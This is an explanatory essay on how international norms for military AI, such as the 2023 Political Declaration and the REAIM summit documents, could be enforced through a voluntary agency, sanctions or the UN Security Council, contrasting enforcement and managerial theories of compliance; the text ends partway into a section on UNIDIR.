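# Enforcing international norms on military AI: voluntary membership, sanctions and the UN Security Council

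## What the norms on military AI say and what enforcing them would involve

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any task, from scheduling truck repairs to choosing what to bomb. Since 2023 governments have agreed several sets of norms for it, which are shared standards of conduct for states, whether or not the law requires them. States sign up by choice, and none of the texts sets a penalty for a state that departs from a norm it has accepted. Some officials and AI executives have proposed an international agency to oversee AI, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Such an agency could report a violator but would need another body to punish it. The body usually suggested is the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions and in which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United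 States each hold a veto. Whether norms can hold with or without such an arrangement depends first on what states have promised.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Much military AI is not involved in the use of force. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, two Pentagon advisers, Steene and Jenks (2023), count payroll, recruitment and promotion software as military AI, alongside weapons and intelligence systems. The controversy is mostly about systems close to the use of force.

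At an army headquarters, software might combine drone video, phone intercepts and old intelligence files, then rank the buildings in a town by how likely each is to shelter enemy fighters. An officer reads the list and decides which ones to strike. This software is a targeting aid, which diplomats call a "decision-support system", and it fires nothing itself. A drone, by contrast, might fly to a stretch of road, circle, compare its camera feed with stored images of tanks, and dive at the first match. A person launches the drone without choosing which tank it will attack.

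The drone is an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The targeting aid falls outside the definition because a person must approve each strike. But an officer with forty buildings to review before noon may approve whatever appears on the screen, a habit known as automation bias. In that case, the two systems differ less in practice than the definitions imply.

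Governments have not settled the definition either. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes a long argument over whether the definition should include the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, because they fear that dropping "identify" would bring in ordinary guided missiles. Other states, including New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues think the dispute reflects states' interests in which weapons a future instrument would leave out. The definition matters for enforcement because a state accused of a breach can reply that the rule never covered its weapon.

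### Treaties, declarations and resolutions

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, and a state that breaks one violates international law. But a binding treaty may still go unenforced. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, is in force but has never had inspectors.

A political declaration is a statement of commitments that governments endorse without accepting a legal obligation. A state that ignores one may damage its reputation. All UN member states can vote on a General Assembly resolution, including those that dislike it, but on matters of peace and security the Assembly can recommend conduct but cannot compel it. It can also commission reports and call meetings. Its December 2025 resolution on military AI, for instance, convened three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026.

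No treaty deals specifically with military AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states in July 2023 to conclude one on autonomous weapons by 2026, but the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which proceed by consensus, had not produced one by the end of 2025. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains that the United States and other military powers prefer non-binding texts because these leave armed forces flexibility and imply that existing law is adequate. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the American declaration an attempt to undermine efforts to get a treaty.

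The basic principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already bind every state, and an army that deliberately attacks civilians commits a crime whether or not software proposed the target. The new norms mostly concern earlier stages, when engineers test a system and officers learn to use it. A state may therefore breach them in a laboratory or a procurement office, years before its army uses the system in combat.

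### The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents

The US State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and a revised text, which 32 states initially endorsed, followed in November. Its ten measures call for endorsing states to use legal reviews or similar steps to keep their military AI within international law, and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems. Each system should have a well-defined use and be tested for that use throughout its life. Operators should have enough training to know the system's limits, and the state should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. For the targeting aid, this would mean roughly that someone had tested it on towns like the one in question, and that the officer reading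 the list knew how often it was wrong.

The Declaration's wording leaves states a lot of room. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures, and the operative verb throughout is "should". Steene and Jenks, one of whom helped to develop the Declaration, defend some of this looseness on the grounds that testing should be more rigorous when failure would have graver consequences, so payroll software does not need the same testing as a weapon. That is reasonable as engineering, but it leaves outsiders with no agreed standard for showing that a state's testing fell short.

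The Declaration provides for no inspections or penalties. Its sixth measure says that a system's methods, data and documentation should be open to audit by the state's own defence personnel, and Steene and Jenks add that it does not require anyone outside that state's defence establishment to be able to audit them. Endorsing states also undertake to announce their commitment publicly and to release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out.

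The February text included a promise, dropped from the November version, that states would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Almost the same sentence appeared a year later in a document from a separate process, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits in 2023. Companies, universities and campaign groups take part alongside governments, and the summit documents address all of them. The Call to Action from REAIM (2023), the summit in The Hague, is the least demanding. It invites states to draw up national strategies and exchange lessons, and its supporters concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will bring. The Blueprint for Action, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is more detailed. It mentions "continuous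 monitoring processes" and "clear accountability frameworks", but only in a list of subjects that states commit to discussing further. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), a summary by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of South Korea, the host, calls the Blueprint a "declarative document".

The Pathways to Action from the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain (REAIM, 2026), comes closest to something an auditor could use. It says states should keep audit trails and documentation across a system's life, have a way to report incidents, and consider procedures for after-action investigations. It also encourages each government to name a responsible official, perhaps a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". A state that did all this would have a record of who built and tested a system, such as a targeting aid, and what happened when it failed.

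The record would stay within the country that kept it, though. Between states, the Pathways offer only voluntary confidence-building measures, such as sharing policies and methods of legal review where national security allows. The closest they come to inspection is a suggestion to explore visits to "facilities or centres of excellence, where feasible and consistent with national security", which would let a government with something to hide refuse a visit as infeasible. The Pathways do not mention penalties. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) does not list the United States, China or Russia among its endorsers.

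### The four steps of enforcement

Enforcement means penalising a state for a breach, or credibly threatening to. Somebody must detect the breach, somebody with recognised authority must find that it was one, somebody must decide on a response, and somebody must impose the penalty. Within a country, police, courts and prisons divide these tasks. To see who would do them for military AI today, suppose that a state which endorsed the Political Declaration uses a targeting aid in war without testing it, and the software repeatedly misidentifies bakeries as arms depots.

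The state's own defence staff would have to detect breaches, because only they have a mandate to look. A foreign intelligence service or a journalist with a source in the headquarters might also find out. To an outside observer, a bombed bakery looks the same whether the software, an officer or an old map was at fault. Unal and Richard (2024) wrote in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, that it was unclear how, at what scale and for which tasks armed forces were using AI in active conflicts.

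Under the Declaration, nobody can issue an authoritative finding, meaning one that governments other than the accuser have reason to accept. The endorsing states meet to exchange good practice, but the text gives them no power to judge each other. A court with jurisdiction could rule on the bakery strike itself under humanitarian law, but it could not hold a state liable merely for breaking a non-binding promise to test software. So each government judges compliance for itself, including the one that carried out the strike.

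Governments then decide how to respond, singly or in groups, unless the Security Council takes up the matter as a threat to the peace. Governments also impose any penalties, because they control access to bank accounts, export licences and visas. Even when the Council orders sanctions, it has no customs officers of its own and relies on member states to carry them out.

Enforcement is therefore weakest at the first step. A government that wanted to act against the state in the example could turn to the Council or national sanctions offices, however badly they may work, but it would struggle to find agreed facts.

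### Proposals for an agency

No international agency for military AI exists. The UN set up two AI bodies in 2025, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Bruun and colleagues point out that both bodies' mandates cover only non-military uses.

The idea of an agency gained its most prominent supporter in June 2023, when Guterres said he would favour one "inspired by what the International Atomic Energy Agency is today", as VOA reported. The suggestion had come from AI executives, according to The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. The following month he addressed the Security Council's first debate on AI. In that speech, which the United Nations published, he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity that would, among other things, administer agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He named the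 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models.

These bodies have very different powers. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and its governing board can report a state to the Security Council. The aviation organisation sets technical standards and audits how well states apply them. The climate panel assesses published research but does no inspections, so an AI body modelled on it could tell governments a great deal about the technology but would not catch anyone breaking a rule. Support for "an agency" may mean support for any of these models, but only the IAEA's includes a route to punishment.

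Guterres was also speaking about AI in general. Two years later, he asked for less in the United Nations' report on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). The report recommends "a dedicated and inclusive process", which in UN language means organised talks. Its summary of governments' views includes a warning against "arbitrary international oversight mechanisms". Some states wanted binding rules, while others saw no need for new legal measures at present.

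Unal and Richard, writing in a personal capacity, set out three options for governing military AI. States could work through existing UN disarmament bodies, create a new UN agency, or continue outside the UN with initiatives such as REAIM and the Political Declaration. The existing bodies do not need to be set up, and the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, can start a process by majority vote. Their record is mixed, however, and the UN Disarmament Commission reached no substantive agreement between 1999 and 2017. Initiatives outside the UN need only the states that want them, and states can bring them into the UN later. Unal and Richard consider the options compatible, so governance need not depend on a single institution. They recommend starting some mechanism under UN auspices, but do not go as far as recommending a new agency.

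They also report that the main objection to a single agency is that AI is too varied for any one mechanism to cover. Some states would rather regulate it sector by sector at home. Unal and Richard add that even a debate about a new UN body would not cover everything AI does in the armed forces. The comparison with the IAEA lends the objection some support. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which they can weigh and seal. A payroll program, a targeting aid and a drone's image recognition may use similar mathematical methods, but they have no common physical material for an inspector to track.

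This is a strong objection to an agency covering all military AI, but a weaker one to an agency covering a short list of uses. States have already started such a list. The 2024 Blueprint names AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat operations, and cyber, electronic and information warfare as uses that may deserve particular attention. An agency could cover only the first two and exclude administrative uses such as payroll. It would still have to work out what its inspectors should ask to see.

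Given how little states have so far been willing to accept, the design that best fits these proposals is a voluntary agency, a standing international body that states may join or leave and that cannot itself punish them. Its members would agree to a set of rules and supply information about the systems the rules cover, perhaps with access to test records or sites. The staff would carry out verification, which is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a state keeps its commitments, and a governing board could then declare a breach. With enough access, the agency could perform the first two steps of enforcement, detection and finding. It would depend on others for the response and the penalty. At most, it could make a referral, a formal report of the breach to the Security Council, and wait for the Council or individual governments to act. The army with the untested targeting aid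 might also belong to a state that had never joined.

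## The case that rules need penalties

Scholars of the enforcement school think that rules that require a lot from states need penalties, and their argument starts from the prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two neighbouring states have both promised not to use drones that pick their own targets. Each would rather live with the ban than have the drones on both sides of the border. But each would do best by building them in secret while the other kept its word, and worst by keeping its word while the other cheated. Each state therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if the ban had held.

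Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns illustrative payoffs to a version of the dilemma in which two countries agree to pause development of the most advanced AI. If both pause, each gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. The ranking of these payoffs is enough to cause the problem. If a country expects its rival to pause, it can get 3.2 by racing or 2.5 by pausing. If it expects its rival to race, it can get 1.0 by racing or 0.6 by pausing. It therefore races in either case. A promise alone doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty for breaking the agreement lowers the 3.2.

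The temptation to break a rule is likely to be greatest in wartime. A government at peace loses little by testing its targeting software for another six months. If the same government is losing ground and short of analysts, it has a lot to gain from using the software now, and its allies may not want to punish it in the middle of a war. A rule without a penalty could therefore seem to work for years and then fail in the first serious conflict.

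### What a good compliance record shows

States keep most of their international agreements, although few of those agreements carry serious penalties, and this is an obvious objection to the claim that rules need penalties. The managerial school blames most breaches on unclear texts, limited capacity and changed circumstances rather than on deliberate cheating. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to that school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accept the compliance record but argue that states choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so the treaties available for study are mostly easy to keep.

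Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that kept its funding, hears few in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler, and she can't detect that by counting mistakes.

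For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. A state that cheats gains until the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs. If the agreed cut is 5 percent, two periods of retaliation are enough to make cheating unprofitable. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the values they chose, but deeper treaties will need stronger penalties wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit.

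The penalty also has to match the cheater's gain, which may differ greatly from the harm to the victim. A response that seems proportionate to the harm can be too weak to deter cheating.

Cold War arms control fits the argument fairly well, because it included limits that were easy to meet. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two countries already had or were building. Its successor left room for their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent.

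The later START agreement is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because it cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent without enforcement provisions. They answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have built without the treaty. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can always argue that a treaty that held without penalties changed states' behavior less than it seemed to.

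Downs and colleagues' best military example is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships and was widely violated. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected. Downs and colleagues cite the title of a 1961 article by the strategist Fred Iklé, "After Detection—What?", to argue that exposing a breach matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

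Penalties helped bring oil tankers into line with pollution rules. For more than two decades after 1954, tankers routinely discharged far more oil at sea than the rules allowed. New rules agreed in 1978 required separate ballast tanks, and ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, much more than the typical fine, and compliance became almost perfect. The penalty does not explain all of the improvement, however, because an inspector can check a tank in port far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean.

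More recent evidence also favours the enforcement school. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), a systematic review that covers security treaties, casts doubt on the value of treaties outside trade and finance that lack enforcement mechanisms. But selection complicates this finding too, because states may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already want to work. Their commitment, rather than the enforcement mechanism, could then explain why those treaties do better.

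The selection problem applies to military AI. A state whose army already tests its software and trains its operators gives up almost nothing by endorsing the 2023 Political Declaration. Even perfect compliance by such states would be weak evidence that they would obey a ban on a weapon they badly wanted.

### The compliance condition

A simple inequality captures the argument. Let G be what a state gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that somebody detects the breach, q the chance that a detected breach leads to punishment, and C the cost of that punishment to the state. The chance of being both caught and punished is p × q, so the expected penalty is p × q × C. The state complies if

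G < p × q × C

Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking a rule, has a 0.5 chance of being detected, and would lose 40 if punished. If punishment follows detection four times in five, q is 0.8 and the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16, which is more than the gain, so the state complies. If the governments that would have to punish it are divided and act only one time in five, q is 0.2 and the expected penalty falls to 4, which is less than the gain, so the state breaks the rule.

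Because the terms multiply, improving one cannot always make up for weakness in another. With q at 0.2, inspectors who caught every breach would raise the expected penalty only to 8, still less than the gain. With the original inspectors, the punishment would have to rise from 40 to more than 100 to outweigh the gain. A voluntary agency could raise p, but q would depend on the Security Council and individual governments.

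Gan's game fits the same condition and gives a more hopeful result. Secretly breaking the pause raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme without needing a court or sanctions committee, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, a loss of 2.2. Punishment always follows timely detection, so q is 1, and a detection chance of about 32 percent (0.7 divided by 2.2) is enough to deter cheating.

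In Gan's example, however, the leading country's time to respond to a secret advance starts at 12 months and shrinks during the pause as computing power grows. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. And even if a 32 percent chance of detection makes cheating not worth the risk, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

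The result also depends heavily on q being 1. Gan can assume this because the punishment benefits the country that carries it out, which gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. Sanctions usually do some harm to the country that imposes them, which gives it a reason to hold back. If the rival restarted only one time in five, a violator certain to be detected would still have an expected loss of just 0.44, less than the gain of 0.7.

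If one of the two states with the drone ban broke it, the other could penalise it by deploying drones of its own. That threat is believable, although carrying it out would end the ban. Retaliation in kind is much less useful against an army that skips tests on its targeting software, because a neighbour that also used untested software would gain nothing and put more civilians at risk.

The condition also leaves out reputation, among other things. A state caught breaking its word may lose partners even if nobody formally punishes it. In the worked example with q at 0.2, a reputational loss of more than 12 on detection would restore compliance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to keep an AI agreement, unless they hold keys that can shut down each other's AI hardware. He adds that reputation matters more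 when states can still gain from trading with one another. A government already at war and under sanctions may have little reputation left to protect.

Domestic law can matter even without foreign monitoring. If national law requires testing, an officer who skips it may face a court martial, whatever the Security Council does.

Mistakes can weaken deterrence. An army may break a testing rule because an engineer botched the test without noticing, and threats do little to prevent such mistakes. Inspectors can also be wrong. If they wrongly find against a compliant state one time in five, complying no longer guarantees safety from punishment. Deterrence then depends on how much breaking the rule raises a state's risk of being found in breach, which is 0.5 − 0.2. Even with q at 0.8, the deterrent falls from 16 to 9.6, just below the gain of 10.

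### What the weapons inspectorates suggest for AI

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to proposals for an AI agency by examining how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have dealt with suspected breaches. Neither inspectorate can impose much of a penalty beyond measures such as suspending a member's privileges, so both rely on the Security Council and individual governments for anything stronger. In the paper's cases, which involve Iran, Syria and Russia, enforcement depended largely on what the major powers wanted.

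Wasil thinks inspectorates' technical findings are valuable, particularly in a crisis, when governments need information from a body they trust. But he warns that no institution can replace the continued support of national leaders, who may change their minds or lose office.

He is writing about agreements to restrict the development of very advanced AI, and he takes some comfort that these need not last for ever. They would have to hold only while researchers learned to build such systems safely, and the researchers might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do it. Rules on military AI have no comparable end date. Armies will probably want targeting software for as long as they fight wars, so a rule on its use would have to survive many changes of government and more than one conflict.

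### Penalties in draft AI treaties

Some researchers have drafted treaties with enforcement clauses. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest AI training runs. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

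A member that suspected a breach would notify the accused state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that did not settle the matter, the complaint could go to an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, members should first try other means, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

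A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it would remain open to Protective Actions.

In the compliance condition, this makes C enormous. The draft also lets any member with credible evidence act without a prior vote, which is meant to keep q high. The Council would review the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate against measured action. The route through the Council is weaker because Council decisions need consensus. China or the United States could therefore block a finding against itself, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can with its veto.

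A threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed state may not be credible. Scher and colleagues think leaders would probably be willing to use limited force once they understood the danger. That is plausible only if leaders see the breach as a threat to their own countries' survival. Few governments would start a war over a badly tested targeting aid, which endangers people only in the war where it is used.

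Even this draft is vague about ordinary penalties. It specifies how many chips make a cluster and gives states 120 days to register clusters, but it describes the Council's sanctions power only as "Call for sanctions". It leaves out which sanctions, how long they would last, and who would bear the cost.

Other proposals have similar gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on detecting violations and does not address how to respond to them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests withdrawing licences to use chips, making chips shut themselves down, or restricting trade. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which special chips would help states prove their compliance but would not punish a breach. Other states would retaliate, probably in part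 by ceasing to comply themselves, and as in Gan's game, this penalty could destroy the agreement.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), takes some principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil examined the inspectorates of both treaties.

One likely reason for the imbalance is that verification is a technical problem on which researchers can make progress by themselves. They can build a chip-monitoring device and try to break it, but they cannot test in a laboratory whether China would sanction Russia. Drafters also need the strongest AI powers to sign, and those powers would face automatic penalties if they cheated.

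Downs and colleagues offer a less charitable explanation, based on trade policy. They argue that political leaders set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when domestic pressure is strong. If governments approach AI the same way, they want weak penalties, and better drafting will not help much.

Very little of this work covers military AI. The treaty drafts mainly restrict the computing power and research used to build advanced models. The chip rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues would cover large military data centres, although the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites and acknowledges that armed forces may not want any monitoring. It contains no rule on how an army selects targets. A targeting aid that ran on an existing model could be lawful under it, and training the image-recognition software in a drone might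 take too little computation for the limits to apply.

The authors come closest to a rule on military conduct in a hypothetical list of steps towards the treaty. In one step, the United States and China would declare that they would not be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The authors attach no penalty to this political declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions lethal autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for international coordination.

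The more inventive penalties in these proposals would also be hard to apply on the battlefield. Shutting down a data centre can stop a large training run, which needs thousands of chips for weeks or months. A drone carries its own processor, so an army that already had ten thousand drones could keep flying them after losing its data centres. Deterring that army would mostly depend on older penalties, such as sanctions and arms embargoes, and on governments willing to impose them.

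## The case that voluntary rules can work without penalties

Sanctions and embargoes target governments that meant to cheat, and the managerial school thinks such governments are uncommon. Its best-known authors are the American lawyers Abram Chayes, who was the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, and Antonia Handler Chayes, who later served as under secretary of the Air Force. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately, so anyone who wants better compliance should first find out what went wrong.

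Chayes and Chayes admit they are assuming that states tend to keep their agreements. Nobody can measure how often states do so, because nobody knows what to count. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh those three borders against the two invasions. The rival claim, that states comply only when it suits them, is just as hard to prove. Chayes and Chayes prefer their own assumption because it is more useful. An analyst who expects calculated cheating will think mostly about sanctions, which are expensive, hard to organise and rarely used.

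Governments may plausibly follow treaty rules without the threat of penalties, partly because of how ministries work. Officials don't have time to reconsider the pros and cons of every rule, so they follow the manual. Once a treaty rule is in the manual, an official who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues who would rather follow it. Compliance is also plausible because governments can refuse to sign a treaty that doesn't suit them.

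### Why states break rules they meant to keep

Chayes and Chayes trace many apparent breaches to unclear wording. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to put early-warning radars along the "periphery" of their territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inside the border, and eventually admitted that it was a breach. Some observers thought the American silence had encouraged the Soviet Union to build it. The word "appropriate" in the 2023 Political Declaration leaves at least as much room for honest disagreement about testing, and for a ministry that wants to see how little it can get away with. More precise wording helps, but it also creates loopholes.

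Other states break rules because they can't keep them. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption. An expert group found that most of those that hadn't were developing countries that lacked the means to collect the figures, so fining them would not have produced any data.

Weak agreements can also become stricter over time. The first ozone agreement, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research. The 1987 protocol required a 50 percent cut in consumption of the main chemicals, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out. Supporters of the REAIM documents can hope for a similar progression from vague principles to real limits. But the ozone protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with states that stayed out, so it is an imperfect example of cooperation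 without penalties.

In their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, Chayes and Chayes recommend managing compliance by requiring regular reports, offering technical help and settling disputes about what a rule means. The state with the untested targeting aid would have to report how it had tested the software. If it left the answer blank, staff at the treaty body would ask why. The ministry might reply that it had no images of towns to test on, and another member could lend it data and engineers. If it insisted that a brief test on a desert range had been "appropriate", the members would argue about what the word required. A government that still refused to comply would find it hard to blame a lack of means or an unclear rule.

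Chayes and Chayes don't expect perfect compliance. American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated it. Security treaties fit their theory less well. They themselves report that governments have dealt severely with suspected breaches of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1970s, American pressure ended plans for plutonium reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan. Even in the Krasnoyarsk case, the United States made progress on future arms agreements depend on resolving the dispute. If military AI is more like nuclear weapons than ozone-depleting chemicals, patient management may need to be backed by some coercion.

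### How a promise could change a defence ministry

Reputation and reciprocity also impose costs on states, but no institution has to order them.

Reputation would probably work best among allies. Suppose a country endorses the Declaration and then wants its targeting aid to send lists of targets to an allied headquarters. The allies' lawyers ask for the test records. If the ministry has none, the allies keep the software off the shared network, the country's generals complain to the minister, and the next budget includes money for testing. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports the first part of this example, arguing that aligned policies make it easier for allied forces to operate together. But this pressure would not work on a country that fights alone, because it has no allied network to lose access to and its enemies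 have no right to ask for its records.

Reciprocity can work between rivals. Two defence ministries might agree to warn each other when an autonomous system malfunctions near their border. If one stopped sending warnings, the other would stop too, so each would have a reason to continue. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that the fear of such responses helped to sustain some US-Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. Both reciprocity and reputation depend on knowing who has complied. Dai observes that treaties supply this information in very different ways; the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, has inspectors to collect it. The Political Declaration leaves each government to decide what to publish about itself.

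Domestic law can hold a government to international rules with less help from abroad. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, and Congress insisted that the tests comply with the traditional reading of the missile treaty. The Pentagon set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the programme, that checked each proposed test against a detailed set of rules. Chayes and Chayes think the unit applied the rules conscientiously. A ministry could do the same for AI by turning the Declaration into a binding order, giving a separate office the power to stop a project, and disciplining managers who bypassed that office.

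The example also has a weakness that would carry over to AI, because a conscientious legal office can keep its own army within the rules without reassuring anyone else. The Pentagon's rules were classified and relied on design details that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

Professional standards work through the people who build and use the systems. An engineer who has learned to test aircraft software to a certain standard is likely to object when a manager wants to skip the tests on a drone. If training courses teach officers to ask how often a targeting aid is wrong, a supplier that cannot answer may lose the contract. Armies also have a selfish interest in accuracy, since software that misidentifies civilian buildings may also misidentify their own trucks.

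### Reviews, tests and incident reports

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry launched at the 2023 summit, has worked many of these ideas into recommendations. Its members include computer scientists, lawyers and security scholars, with the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun as chair. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) has five core recommendations. States should:

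- base military AI on international law and ethical principles;
- agree "at a legally binding level" that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons;
- adopt national policies that keep humans responsible for AI systems and require rigorous testing;
- set up a permanent international dialogue;
- create a network of experts to help governments that lack expertise.

The nuclear recommendation is the firmest, but the commission says states could pursue it through "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", and only an agreement would normally be binding.

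The more detailed advice starts with legal reviews. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. A drone that picks its own targets clearly needs such a review, but lawyers can disagree about whether a targeting aid that only ranks buildings needs one. GC REAIM thinks weapons reviews may not be enough now that companies do much of the development. It also wants evaluations before deployment, contracts that make suppliers show early how they have reduced risks, and further legal audits once a system is in use.

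The commission proposes that armies test AI as rigorously as other safety-critical systems and retest it after significant updates. An international repository would collect testing standards and good practice, and states would assess their own readiness and have their peers review the result. This would give "appropriate" a clearer meaning without anyone having to renegotiate the Declaration. A state could still pass its own assessment by grading itself too generously, and the proposal gives its peers no way to penalise it for that.

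Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, a serving Australian officer, was one of the commission's expert advisers. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) presented his role as giving the army a say in the commission's work. People like him could tell the drafters what soldiers can do in practice and take the resulting standards back to the offices that write doctrine in their own militaries.

Small defence ministries may need practical tools as well as advice. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, expects most states to buy or license advanced military AI rather than develop it. A supplier might then keep access to the system and update it remotely, so an army could end up using software that differs from the version it tested. Argüello recommends model contract clauses, supplier checklists, voluntary peer reviews and practice exercises,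 all of which states could share without revealing sensitive capabilities. She borrows several of these from nuclear safety and security, where states have cooperated without trusting each other much.

Incident reports are harder to share. GC REAIM wants armies to record malfunctions internally and an expert network to maintain an international repository of incidents. Armies could learn a lot from one another's failures, but an enemy who reads that a drone mistakes hay bales for tanks can use hay bales as decoys. States will probably share general categories of failure, or incidents that could start a war by accident, well before they share the details engineers need.

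The commission's other legally binding proposal is an agreement to prevent military AI incidents in peacetime and the accidental escalation they could cause. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft after a series of accidents. GC REAIM credits that agreement with sharply reducing the risk of unintended clashes, and thinks it succeeded because it dealt with a war neither side wanted. That is a good reason to expect rivals to agree on warning procedures for autonomous ships or drones, but it offers much less support for rules on testing, where an army may gain by cheating. Breaches of testing rules are also harder to detect, because a captain can see a ship coming too close but not whether its software passed a test.

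### The UN institute's centre and industry guidelines

Some of this help may come from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research body in Geneva, which launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) describes plans for research, private dialogue, training, guidance for national strategies and a lexicon of terms. UNIDIR published the strategy guidance in October as *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security* (2026).

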